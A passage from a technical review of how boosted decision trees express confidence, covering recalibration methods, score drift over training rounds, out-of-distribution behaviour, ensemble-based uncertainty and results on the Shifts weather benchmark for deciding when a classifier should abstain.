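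After 1,024 rounds, the points formed an S on all eight problems. The fraction of positives rose with the vote share, but too steeply. Inputs with a clear majority for plus were typically positive more often than the vote share implied, and inputs with a clear majority for minus less often. Vote shares came close to 0 or 1 on only one problem, recognising the letter O, where just 3% of examples were positive. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tracked the vote shares on one data set from round 1 to round 1,024 and saw them move steadily towards the middle.

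They explain this drift by noting that AdaBoost enlarges the margins of examples near the boundary by reducing those of easy ones. Later trees concentrate on hard examples and can vote the wrong way on an easy one. As with LightGBM's small margins, the vote share then falls even though there is no new reason to doubt the label.

The rising curve supports the claim that predictions with large scores are likely to be right. However, each bin averages over many kinds of input, so it could hide a small group of inputs with large scores and frequent errors.

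### What recalibration repairs

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested two ways of turning votes into better probabilities. Platt scaling fits the curve 1/(1 + e^(Af + B)), where f is the score, to labelled examples, choosing A and B by maximum likelihood. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and starts with each as its own group, whose average is its outcome, 0 or 1. It then merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average, until no such pair remains.

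The table gives the mean cross-entropy over the eight problems. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so lower is better. The log-odds formula is 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), which inverts the ideal relation between AdaBoost's score F and the probability of the plus label.

| Source of the probability | Boosted stumps | Boosted full-sized trees |
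|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Vote share with isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds formula | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting with logistic loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both lowered cross-entropy by more than a fifth. Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than about 2,000 calibration examples, because isotonic regression's step function can fit noise more easily than Platt scaling's two-parameter curve.

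These gains do not mean that abstention improved. As an example, we use 1,000 invented test predictions in five equal groups. The pattern is the same for both labels, so we can fit the corrections to confidence directly. Platt scaling then gives a confidence of about 1/(1 + e^(−5|f|)). In each row, the last two columns describe a system that answers the predictions in that row and every row above it.

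| Confidence | Vote share | Share correct | Platt | Isotonic | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 92% | 90.5% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 91% | 88% | 90.5% | 40% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 81% | 82% | 81% | 60% | 12.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 80% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 100% | 20.2% |

A system that requires a probability of 80% abstains on every input if it uses vote shares. After either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, it answers the top three groups, with a selective risk of 12.7%. These corrections make the threshold meaningful, but a cut-off just below 0.3 on the raw confidence would have accepted the same 600 inputs. Platt scaling does not change the risk-coverage curve. Isotonic regression merges the top two groups, so the system can reach 20% coverage only by choosing at random within the merged group.

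Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also found that, after calibration, boosted trees had a lower squared error than nine other methods, including random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Once a model is calibrated, its remaining squared error depends on how well its scores separate likely positives from likely negatives. The uncorrected votes therefore already contained good information about which cases were uncertain, but their scale was wrong.

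### More rounds, larger scores

For full-sized trees, the log-odds formula gave worse probabilities than the uncorrected vote share. The formula uses the raw score F, which drifts in the opposite direction from the normalised score. Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007), in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*, traced this drift in simulations with known true probabilities.

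In one simulation, inputs were points in a square, and the probability of a plus label was 1 near the centre and fell gradually to 0 with distance. With 1,000 training examples and small trees, AdaBoost's implied probabilities were fairly accurate after five rounds, but after 800 rounds too many were close to 0 or 1. By then LogitBoost, a variant that minimises logistic loss, gave almost every input a probability above 90% or below 10%. The 50% boundary remained accurate throughout.

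In a second simulation, Mease and colleagues selected test inputs whose true probability of the plus class was between 0.7 and 0.8. The ideal AdaBoost score for these inputs is between 0.42 and 0.69, but the median score grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds and exceeded 6 by round 800, which corresponds to a probability above 99.999%.

This growth gradually makes a fixed threshold ineffective. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 1.10, and the system should abstain on all of these inputs because even a perfect classifier would be wrong on 20% to 30% of them. At a steady rate of growth, the median score passes 1.10 after about 150 rounds, and from then on the system answers more than half of them. Continued training raises coverage even though the inputs are no easier to classify.

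A fixed threshold on the normalised score can instead become too strict as training continues. The total voting weight can grow faster than the raw score, so an input that clears the threshold early in training may later fall below it. Anyone who retrains a model with a different number of rounds therefore needs to choose the threshold again on held-out data.

Mease and colleagues conclude that the size of the score mostly reflects the number of boosting rounds. That is true of the scores' overall level, but growth shared by all the scores would not change their order. They measured errors in the probabilities but did not check whether the order was preserved or whether recalibrating on held-out data would have corrected the scale. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's curves still rose after 1,024 rounds, which suggests that much of the order is preserved.

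### The dispute over log-odds

Friedman and colleagues interpreted AdaBoost as a way of estimating half the log-odds. Mease and colleagues object that this interpretation predicts the wrong behaviour on finite data, because boosting's classifications can keep improving while its probability estimates get worse. The table shows their results after 800 rounds, where squared loss is the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities.

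| Training data | Lowest possible error | Test error, AdaBoost / LogitBoost | Squared loss, AdaBoost / LogitBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 10 columns | 3% | 10% / 12% | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| 5,000 examples, 10 columns | 22% | 28% / 29% | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| 500 examples, 10 columns | 3% | 23% / 25% | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| 5,000 examples, 1,000 columns | 3% | 34% / 35% | 0.27 / 0.28 |

The first row repeats a simulation by Friedman and colleagues, and its probabilities are reasonably accurate. They get much worse with fewer examples or more columns. In the last row, every true probability is 3% or 97%, so predicting 50% for every input would give a squared loss of only 0.22. AdaBoost's probabilities had a higher loss than that, although it classified far better than chance.

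The two sides are partly describing different situations. The log-odds result applies to the score that minimises the expected loss with unlimited data. Mease and colleagues describe what happens when trees can separate the training examples completely, so that ever larger scores keep lowering the training loss. They accept calling boosting a form of logistic regression, provided one also accepts that the best classifier may need badly overfitted probabilities. For abstention, the practical question is whether the same stopping point can give both good classifications and good probability estimates.

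Early stopping does not always work. Stopping after five rounds worked for the points in the square, but in the simulation with 1,000 columns, the probability estimates deteriorated from the first round while the classification error kept falling. Using stumps slowed the deterioration but did not prevent it.

Switching to the logistic loss does not solve the problem either, because minimizing it on separable data also drives the scores towards infinity. LogitBoost's probabilities were worse than AdaBoost's in all four rows of the table. Shrinkage (a small learning rate) gives finer control over when to stop, because at a rate of 0.1 the score takes roughly ten times as many rounds to reach a given size. Mease and colleagues mention this remedy but do not test it.

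Their own solution uses only the sign of the score. To find the inputs where the probability of plus exceeds 90%, they put nine copies of each negative example in the training set. An input with a true probability of 90% is then equally likely to be plus or minus, so an ordinary boosted classifier places its boundary there. They add small random changes to the copies, because boosting would classify identical examples the same way in every round and the boundary would drift back towards 50%. Repeating this for nine cut-offs from 10% to 90% gives a rough estimate of the probability. With 500 examples and a lowest possible error of about 22%, this method cut squared loss from 0.19 to 0.07.

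A system could use the same idea to decide directly when to abstain. If an error is ten times as bad as abstaining, the system needs only the classifiers for 90% and 10%. It predicts plus above the 90% boundary, minus below the 10% boundary, and abstains between them. This takes more training but does not rely on the size of any score.

### Training margins and held-out margins

A model's scores on its own training examples are too favourable, because each example helped to set the leaf values that later score it. If a leaf contains only one training example, and that example is positive, the leaf votes positive and is bound to be right about it. But if only 70% of new inputs that reach the leaf are positive, the vote is wrong for the other 30%, and the training margin does not reflect those errors. The letter-recognition classifier of Schapire and colleagues likewise had large margins on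 every training example but still misclassified some test letters.

Recalibrating on training scores fails for the same reason. When boosting separates the training data, every negative example scores lower than every positive one. Isotonic regression then fits a single step from 0 to 1, so every prediction gets a probability of 0 or 1. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana avoided this with three-fold cross-validation. They scored each third of the data with a model trained on the other two thirds, then fitted the correction to the pooled scores.

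Held-out margins also give the selective risk directly. If 4% of them are below −0.3 and 56% are above 0.3, a system with a threshold of 0.3 has 60% coverage and a selective risk of 4/60, or 6.7%. The same calculation on training data that the classifier separates would always give a selective risk of zero.

*Boosting Revisited* (Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) compares the test-set margins of AdaBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM on 20 data sets with those of six methods that solve an optimisation problem to reset all the voting weights whenever they add a tree. The earliest such method used a linear programme to maximise the minimum margin. Later ones target other features of the margin distribution. For example, MD-Boost favours a high average margin and a low variance, while NM-Boost, introduced in the paper, gives extra weight to negative margins.

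On the two data sets with plotted margins, neither the minimum margin nor the margin variance tracked test accuracy, and methods with many very large positive margins were not always the most accurate. With decision stumps, MD-Boost averaged 78.5% accuracy over the 20 data sets, against 80.8% for NM-Boost and 80.7% for XGBoost. NM-Boost's tuning parameter also strongly affected the spread of its test margins, so a confidence of 0.5 can mean different things at different settings of the same method.

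The benchmark also compared trees that vote +1 or −1 with trees that output a confidence based on the mix of training labels in each leaf. Akkerman and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy overall, but they did not measure selective risk, which can differ greatly between models with the same accuracy. On the banana data set, one method used a single stump and matched the 62.5% accuracy of AdaBoost with 100 stumps. A single stump that votes +1 or −1 gives every input a confidence of 1, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Four such stumps allow at most eight levels of confidence. Confidence-based leaves would provide more levels, but the benchmark did not test whether they would rank errors better.

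### Current libraries and tabular foundation models

Today's boosting libraries usually need less correction than AdaBoost did. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. One part covered 104 two-label tabular data sets and eight types of model, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The study compared the methods with one another by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The uncorrected models won about 50% of these comparisons and the best correction about 60%, so no correction helped consistently. Isotonic regression and other methods that fit step functions tended to do worse than those that fit smooth curves.

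The gains were clearer for newer models, mostly tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. On 30 data sets, the best corrections won over 70% of comparisons, while the uncorrected models won fewer than half. These averages cover many types of model, and only three of the eight in the first group are gradient-boosting libraries.

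*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compares 21 classifiers on 30 data sets, mostly with default settings. The foundation model TabICL had the best average rank on log-loss (cross-entropy), at 2.5, and CatBoost came second at 3.8. Across all classifiers, Platt scaling improved log-loss in only about half of cases, and recalibration generally made CatBoost worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that part of this decline may have occurred because setting aside examples for calibration left the recalibrated models with fewer to train on.

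Recalibration barely changed their measure of ranking, the AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Abstention needs a slightly different ranking, by confidence in the predicted class. Adding 1 to every signed score leaves the AUC unchanged but can make a weak positive prediction look more confident than a strong negative one.

Good calibration supports abstention when nothing has shifted. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its selective risk at any threshold is the average of one minus the stated probability among the inputs it answers. When half of the answers have a probability of 95% and half have 99%, the risk is 3%. Raising the threshold can't increase this average, and how far it falls depends on how widely the probabilities vary. But the model that ranked best on one of Manokhin and Grønhaug's calibration measures gave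 every input the overall frequency of positives, so its probabilities can't show which inputs to abstain on. Neither of these 2026 studies reports risk-coverage curves, so their evidence about ranking errors is indirect.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports calibration slopes between 0.91 and 1.08 before Platt scaling, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the log-odds are too extreme. Its results also show that two models can rank equally well on average but disagree about which individual cases clear a threshold. The LightGBM and CatBoost models had almost identical AUCs (about 0.86 to 0.87). But at the same approval rate, 87% of a set of reference applicants chosen by their XGBoost scores passed under LightGBM, and only 78% to 82% passed under CatBoost.

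## What boosted trees do with inputs unlike the training data

For new inputs from the training distribution, predictions with larger boosted scores are usually more likely to be correct. The score of an input unlike the training data comes from training examples elsewhere in the input space, and the structure of the trees determines which ones.

### The score beyond the last split

A decision tree sends every input, however unusual, to one of its leaves and gives it that leaf's output.

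Suppose a bank predicts repayment (plus) or default (minus) from annual income alone, and its training data contain incomes from 10,000 to 150,000. Boosting has produced three stumps, with cuts at 30,000, 60,000 and 110,000 and voting weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each votes plus above its cut and minus below it.

| Income | Votes | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | − − − | −1.0 |
| 45,000 | + − − | −0.2 |
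| 80,000 | + + − | 0.5 |
| 130,000 | + + + | 1.0 |
| 2,000,000 | + + + | 1.0 |

The applicant who earns two million gets the highest possible confidence, although nobody in the training data earned even a tenth as much. An applicant whose income was mistyped with three extra zeros would get the same score.

Confidence can also be low far from the data. If the third stump voted minus above 110,000 and plus below, every income above 110,000 would get a score of 0.5. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would then abstain on the applicant with two million, but it would also abstain on applicants with 130,000, because they get the same score.

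The same reasoning applies to larger trees and more columns. Every cut on a numerical column lies between two training values, so replacing a value above the training maximum with the maximum, or a value below the minimum with the minimum, doesn't change any tree's output. An input x therefore has the same score as x′, the input obtained by moving each out-of-range value to the nearest end of the training range. A linear classifier's score, by contrast, keeps growing with distance from the boundary.

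The adjusted input x′ can still be unlike anything in the training data. The bank's training data may include applicants aged 18 to 80 and incomes up to 150,000, but no 18-year-old who earns 150,000. The model scores such an applicant by combining values from leaves fitted mostly to older high earners with values from leaves fitted mostly to poorer teenagers, and there is no training example to check the result against.

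### Measuring disagreement

A single score does not show whether a confident prediction is based on many similar training cases or carried over from dissimilar ones. Training several boosted models and checking where they disagree may help. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) tested this with the CatBoost library in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*.

They separate two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise or overlap between the classes, for example when applicants with identical records have different outcomes. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of data about an input. For classification, they measure both with entropy, which for two labels is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the probability of plus. Entropy is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1.

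Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability. Data uncertainty is the average of the models' separate entropies. Knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, so it is zero when all the models give the same probability. The table gives four invented cases with two models.

| Probabilities of plus | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
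|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 95% and 85% | 0.325 | 0.311 | 0.014 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Total uncertainty can hide disagreement between models. In the third row, the two models differ by ten percentage points, but knowledge uncertainty makes up only about 4% of the total.

For a single model, total uncertainty is the entropy of its predicted probability. With two labels and the logistic loss, this entropy falls as the size of the score, |F(x)|, rises, so ranking inputs from least to most uncertain is the same as ranking them from most to least confident. Results for a single model's uncertainty therefore also apply to a threshold on |F(x)|.

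### Three ways to obtain several models

The simplest method trains ten models independently, fitting each new tree to a random half of the training examples so that the models differ. The amount of disagreement between them is not guaranteed to match the actual lack of knowledge.

Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting has a firmer theoretical basis. It adds random noise to the targets that each new tree fits, and it shrinks the current total slightly before adding the tree. As the number of rounds grows, the resulting models approach random draws from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over models that favours those that fit the data well without extreme leaf values. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and each model in the experiments had 1,000 trees.

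Both methods take ten times as much computation as a single model. Malinin and colleagues also propose a virtual ensemble, which needs only one model. They train a Langevin model with 1,000 trees and treat shortened versions of it as separate models, keeping one version for every 50 trees in the second half of training. They take no versions from the first half because the guarantee applies only late in training. A prediction already requires adding up the trees in order, so saving the partial sums takes almost no extra computation. But the shortened models share most of their trees, so they tend to agree.

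Malinin and colleagues first tried these methods on two artificial problems. In one, the models predicted a number from two categorical columns with nine possible values each, which gives 81 combinations. A heart-shaped group of combinations had no training examples, while every other combination had 1,000. Inside the heart, the estimates of total uncertainty were arbitrary. Knowledge uncertainty, here the variance of the models' predicted means, separated the heart perfectly from the rest. The virtual ensemble also identified the heart, though its values for knowledge uncertainty were much smaller.

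The other problem had continuous features and three classes arranged in spirals. Total uncertainty was high along the class boundaries and in some sectors outside the training data. Malinin and colleagues attribute these sectors to the way trees extend their predictions at the edge of the data outwards unchanged. Knowledge uncertainty distinguished regions outside the training data from class boundaries, but the boundaries were still faintly visible in it, probably because each model placed its splits there slightly differently. The virtual ensemble did not reliably distinguish the two.

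### Predicting errors and spotting foreign inputs

Malinin and colleagues ran their main experiments on eight binary classification and ten regression data sets. They evaluated the uncertainty estimates on two tasks.

They used the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well uncertainty ranks errors. The system hands its least certain cases first to an expert, who answers them correctly. Plotting the remaining errors against the number of cases handed over gives a curve that falls to zero. The ratio is the area between this curve and the curve for a random order, divided by the corresponding area for a perfect order. As a percentage, it is 100 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

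The ten invented predictions used earlier to illustrate selective risk include four errors. Handing over the cases one at a time, most uncertain first, leaves 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and then 0 errors. The area under the curve of remaining errors is 12, compared with 20 for a random order and 8 for a perfect one. The prediction-rejection ratio is therefore (20 − 12)/(20 − 8), or 67%.

They measured how well uncertainty identifies foreign inputs with the AUC (also called AUC-ROC), which here is the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. An AUC of 50% is chance level, and below 50% the model tends to be more confident about foreign inputs than about familiar ones.

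The table gives the classification results in percent. Where two numbers appear, the first is for models trained on random halves of the data and the second is for Langevin models. Disagreement means the knowledge uncertainty of ten models.

| Data set | Ranking errors, one model | Ranking errors, disagreement | Foreign inputs, one model | Foreign inputs, disagreement | Foreign inputs, virtual ensemble |
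|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72 / 72 | 49 / 49 | 53 / 50 | 89 / 89 | 85 |
| Amazon | 71 / 69 | 64 / 61 | 86 / 87 | 88 / 74 | 67 |
| Click | 43 / 44 | 22 / 22 | 61 / 67 | 91 / 92 | 90 |
| Internet | 76 / 79 | 69 / 72 | 67 / 68 | 87 / 89 | 81 |
| KDD-Appetency | 68 / 69 | 64 / 54 | 29 / 48 | 90 / 91 | 93 |
| KDD-Churn | 47 / 45 | 33 / 35 | 81 / 57 | 99 / 98 | 92 |
| KDD-Upselling | 56 / 56 | 45 / 49 | 53 / 51 | 97 / 97 | 78 |
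| Kick | 44 / 45 | 34 / 34 | 45 / 37 | 98 / 98 | 89 |

A single model's uncertainty distinguished its errors from its correct predictions much better than chance on all eight data sets. The total uncertainty of ten models scored within one point of the single model each time, so using more models barely helped. Disagreement between the models, used alone, did worse on every data set. Most errors on familiar data seem to come from noise and class overlap, where separately trained models make similar predictions.

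For foreign inputs, the single model's confidence was close to useless on Adult and KDD-Upselling and misleading on Kick. The most extreme value was 29, on KDD-Appetency. If the abstention rate on familiar inputs were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%, the abstention rate on foreign inputs would average only 29%. A confidence threshold would therefore let through a larger share of foreign inputs than of familiar ones, on average.

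Disagreement scored 87 or more on every data set with the first kind of ensemble. Total uncertainty, computed from the average of the ten models' probabilities, did much worse, scoring only 52 on both Adult and Kick. This is because data uncertainty outweighs the disagreement in the total, as in the table of invented probabilities.

The two single models also differed. On KDD-Churn, their error rates were 7.3% and 7.2% and their rankings of errors were similar, but their values for foreign inputs were 81 and 57. Tests on familiar data would give no reason to expect the gap on foreign inputs.

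Amazon is an exception to the general pattern. A single model scored 86 to 87 there, while disagreement among the Langevin models scored only 74 and the virtual ensemble scored lower still. The virtual ensemble beat the single models on the other seven classification data sets, but its regression results were poor and often below chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that categorical columns, which all the classification data sets contain, make the shortened models more varied. Every method scored below 50 on the regression data set Kin8nm, so disagreement is not always a reliable signal either.

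Like boosted trees, random forests make constant predictions beyond the edge of the training data, but their trees are trained independently. Malinin and colleagues divided one forest of 1,000 trees into ten groups and measured disagreement between them, which worked about as well as training ten forests. The forests' total uncertainty was also better for detecting inputs unlike the training data than the Langevin ensembles' on seven of the eight classification data sets, for example by 81 to 50 on KDD-Appetency. Constant predictions beyond the data therefore do not fully explain how confident the boosted models were. However, the forests were worse at ranking errors on seven of the eight data sets.

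### What these tests can show about abstention

Malinin and colleagues took the foreign inputs from unrelated data sets, using data about songs for most of the tests and measurements from medical scans for the others. They rescaled the numerical columns with the means and variances of the training data and filled the categorical columns with random known categories. These inputs differ from the training data in many columns at once, whereas a new loan applicant may be unusual in only one or two.

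These inputs also have no correct label for the task. A song has no loan repayment outcome, for example, so the AUC-ROC does not measure whether the model's predictions are wrong. A model may classify an unfamiliar applicant correctly. Neither disagreement nor the score can detect a pure concept shift. Measuring selective risk under shift requires labelled cases, such as weather records from new places and periods.

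Even a high AUC-ROC can mean many false alarms when foreign inputs are rarer than in the test sets, which contained equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs. If 100 of 100,000 loan applications are foreign, a disagreement threshold that flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest will flag 90 foreign applications and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged applications will be foreign.

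Disagreement among boosted trees also cannot show that an input x lies outside the training range. Each model gives x the same score as x′, the version moved back inside the range, so the models disagree about x exactly as much as they disagree about x′. If ten models all predict repayment with full confidence at an income of 150,000, they also do so at two million, and knowledge uncertainty is zero in both cases. The high knowledge uncertainty in the experiments probably reflects unfamiliar combinations of feature values and thinly covered edges of the training data, where separately trained models can differ more. A method that estimates the density of the training data directly does not have this limitation.

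### Boosted trees and neural networks compared

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) repeated the test for foreign inputs on 23 data sets with ordered labels, such as credit ratings. They trained ensembles of ten LightGBM models with default settings on random halves of the data and compared them with ensembles of ten small neural networks. The foreign inputs came from the same song data.

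The neural networks were badly overconfident. By my count from the detailed results, their data (aleatoric) uncertainty gave an AUC-ROC below 50 on all 23 data sets, with a highest value of 34. Their knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty did better on every data set but was still below 50 on five.

With LightGBM, data uncertainty scored above 50 on 16 of the 23. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest this is because trees do not extrapolate. A neural network's score can keep growing as inputs move further from the training data, while a tree sends an unfamiliar input to the nearest existing leaf. If the training examples in that leaf have mixed labels, the prediction is uncertain.

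This explanation depends on which leaves the foreign inputs reach. A leaf at the edge of the data can just as easily contain examples with a single label, as in the income example, and its prediction is then confident. On seven data sets, the LightGBM models had lower data uncertainty on foreign inputs than on familiar ones. Four of the values were very low (8 on ESL, 12 on LEV, 17 on SWD and 22 on ERA). Mixed leaves may explain many of the results, but they don't always prevent confident predictions on foreign inputs.

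Knowledge uncertainty was more dependable than data uncertainty. It averaged 72 over the 23 data sets, compared with 58, and was higher on 17 of them. But it fell below 50 on three, so the values near 90 that Malinin and colleagues found with CatBoost do not hold for every data set. Many of the 23 data sets were small. The smallest had 74 examples, which leaves seven or eight familiar test inputs in each round of the ten-fold cross-validation.

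The results for ranking errors mostly agree with those of the CatBoost study. Total uncertainty did better than knowledge uncertainty on 16 data sets, worse on six and equally well on one. The largest clear exception was the white wine data set, where the prediction-rejection ratio was 44 for knowledge uncertainty and 38 for total uncertainty.

Entropy ignores the order of the labels, so it is the same whether a model splits its probability evenly between "good" and "very good" or between "poor" and "excellent". For ordered labels, Haas and Hüllermeier instead use a series of yes-no questions, such as whether the rating is above "fair", and add up the uncertainty of the answers. With five ratings there are four questions, and a split between neighbouring ratings makes one answer uncertain, while a split between the lowest and highest makes all four uncertain.

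The variance version of this method ranked errors best overall when both the number and the size of the errors counted. The entropy version was best for foreign inputs with LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. Switching measures can reverse a result. On the Machine CPU data, LightGBM's data uncertainty had an AUC-ROC of 33 with ordinary entropy and 83 with the variance of the numbered labels. The failures on ESL, LEV, SWD and ERA remained under both measures.

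### Uncertainty estimates from a single model

Training ten models can take too much computation for a system in use, so researchers have tried to get more information from one. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in Gradient Boosting via Cyclical Gradient MCMC*, by Tan, Huertas and Zhao, addresses the weakness of virtual ensembles. Quite different sets of trees can fit the same training data about equally well, and each corresponds to a mode (peak) of the Bayesian posterior. A single Langevin model tends to stay near one mode, so the shortened versions of it that form a virtual ensemble agree even where another equally good model would differ.

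Their method divides training into cycles and multiplies the boosting targets by a factor that changes within each cycle. The factor starts high, which lets the model move quickly away from its current mode. It then follows a cosine curve down to a fixed minimum, where the added noise is relatively stronger and lets the model explore the region it has reached. For example, a factor that starts at 4 and has a minimum of 1 reaches 2 halfway through the cycle and 1 after two thirds. The method saves one shortened model at the end of each cycle. A variant also uses a different random subset of the training data in the early stage of each cycle.

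Tan and colleagues report that both versions detected inputs unlike the training data much better than an ordinary virtual ensemble. They expect most of the theory behind Langevin boosting to carry over, but leave the proof to future work. Both versions can still miss inputs that lie beyond a well-covered edge of the training data, because each saved model is still a sum of trees.

*Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* (Brophy and Lowd, 2022) introduces IBUG, a method that works with any boosted model that predicts a number. For a new input, IBUG counts how many trees place each training example in the same leaf as that input. It then takes the k examples with the highest counts and uses the variance of their outcomes as the uncertainty of the prediction. If a model predicts a house price of 300,000, the uncertainty is small when the most similar houses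 sold for between 290,000 and 310,000, and large when they sold for between 150,000 and 450,000.

IBUG uses held-out data to choose k and to correct variances that are consistently too small or too large. On 21 benchmark data sets and one artificial one, its probabilistic predictions were similar to or better than those of earlier methods. These included the CatBoost method of Malinin and colleagues; NGBoost, which trains trees to predict a variance as well as a mean; and PGBM, which estimates a mean and a variance for each leaf.

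Brophy and Lowd describe the nearest-neighbour approach as well suited to data uncertainty. It is less suited to inputs unlike the training data, because it always finds the k most similar training examples, even if none is very similar. In the income example, IBUG would compare the applicant who earns two million with training applicants who earn more than 110,000, since they share a leaf in all three trees. If those applicants all repaid, the variance of their outcomes, coded as 1 for repayment and 0 for default, would be zero. IBUG replaces a variance of zero with the smallest positive variance it found on the held-out data, so before any final correction this applicant would get the lowest uncertainty the method allows.

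## Error and confidence on data sets with natural shift

The songs and medical scans used as foreign inputs had no correct label for the task, so those tests could not show whether a confident prediction was wrong. Labelled data from a later month, another region or a different population makes it possible to check this. Several benchmarks now supply such data for tabular problems, but most of the published results concern accuracy rather than confidence.

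### Weather from other climates and months

The most detailed evidence on boosted trees comes from the ten million weather records released with *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021). The records are from the Yandex forecasting service and cover the year from September 2018. Each record has 123 meteorological features, such as humidity, pressure and the output of other forecasting models. The classification task is to predict which of nine combinations of cloud and precipitation the local weather station reported.

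The training set has 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates, all dated before early April 2019. Half of the evaluation set comes from the same climates and months, and half from snow and polar climates between mid-May and early July 2019. A smaller development set combines records like those in the training set with records from snow climates in July and August. The models' input columns did not include climate type.

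Malinin and colleagues trained ten CatBoost models with different random seeds and evaluated them individually and as an ensemble. Because there are nine labels, each model produces one total per label rather than a single signed score, then converts the totals into probabilities. The researchers measured confidence by the highest probability for the ensemble and by the entropy of the probabilities for the single models.

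To evaluate confidence, Malinin and colleagues again handed the least certain cases to an imagined expert. A retention curve plots the error rate over the whole set against the share of predictions kept. Its height is coverage times selective risk, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If the error rate is e, handing over cases in random order gives a straight line with an area of e/2, while a perfect order gives an area of e²/2. Rescaling each published area between these two values gives a prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 100 for a perfect one. The last column of the table lists these ratios, which are not in the paper.

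| Test set and model | Accuracy, familiar half | Accuracy, shifted half | Area, whole set | Ranking, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, one CatBoost model | 67.0% | 47.5% | 0.1666 | 39 |
| Development, ten CatBoost models | 68.5% | 50.3% | 0.1522 | 42 |
| Evaluation, one CatBoost model | 66.7% | 44.5% | 0.1799 | 34 |
| Evaluation, ten CatBoost models | 68.2% | 46.7% | 0.1640 | 40 |
| Evaluation, one neural network | 67.0% | 45.9% | 0.1705 | 39 |
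| Evaluation, ensemble of neural networks | 68.6% | 48.0% | 0.1576 | 43 |

On the evaluation set, the single CatBoost model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy outside its training domain. It still did better than always predicting the most common class, which would have been 30% accurate there. Its confidence also ranked errors better than chance. Using ten models reduced the area by 0.016. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from higher accuracy and the rest from better ranking.

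The neural network in the table is a transformer designed for tabular data. It was about as accurate as CatBoost on familiar records and slightly more accurate on shifted ones. A single network ranked errors better than a single CatBoost model and about as well as the CatBoost ensemble. The ensemble of networks ranked them better than the CatBoost ensemble.

Malinin and colleagues also report F1 at 95% coverage, which can be used to recover a point on the risk-coverage curve. F1 combines the share of kept predictions that are right with the share of right predictions that are kept. It was 71.6% for the single CatBoost model. Since 55.5% of all the model's predictions were right, those both kept and right made up 0.716 × (0.95 + 0.555)/2, or about 53.9%, of the whole set. Abstaining on the least certain 5% therefore lowered selective risk from 44.5% to 43.3%. A perfect ranking would have lowered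 it to 41.6%, but about a third of the discarded predictions were right.

### What the mixed scores hide

The retention scores cover only the whole evaluation set, which mixes familiar and shifted records. A confidence score can do well on this mixture just by separating the two halves, because predictions on shifted records are wrong more often. One that ranked every shifted record below every familiar one, and ordered the records within each half at random, would reach 22 on the ranking scale. The single CatBoost model reached 34. The published figures therefore do not show whether its more confident predictions were right more often among snow and polar records alone.

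CatBoost's confidence was only moderately good at separating shifted records from familiar ones. The ensemble's highest probability gave an AUC of 66% on this task, compared with 83% for disagreement between the models. For finding errors, however, the highest probability did better than disagreement. The earlier CatBoost experiments with foreign inputs showed the same pattern, but the shift here is one that a forecasting service could encounter.

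The results for temperature prediction were more worrying. Each CatBoost model predicted a variance along with the temperature, and the retention curve used squared error. The single models had an area of 2.32 on the evaluation set, while a random order would have given about 2.33. Their predicted variances were therefore almost useless for deciding which forecasts to hand over, at least when large errors count heavily. The ensemble's area was 1.34, against 2.00 for a random order. Because this is a regression problem, these results do not show that classification scores fail in the same way.

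### How much of the loss comes from the shift

Accuracy can fall because the model suits the new data badly or because the new data are harder to predict. Malinin and colleagues separated these causes, and the effects of time from those of climate, by adding the missing climates, the missing months or both to the training data. The table gives the accuracy of single CatBoost models on the same evaluation records.

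| Additional training data | Familiar half | Shifted half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 44.5% |
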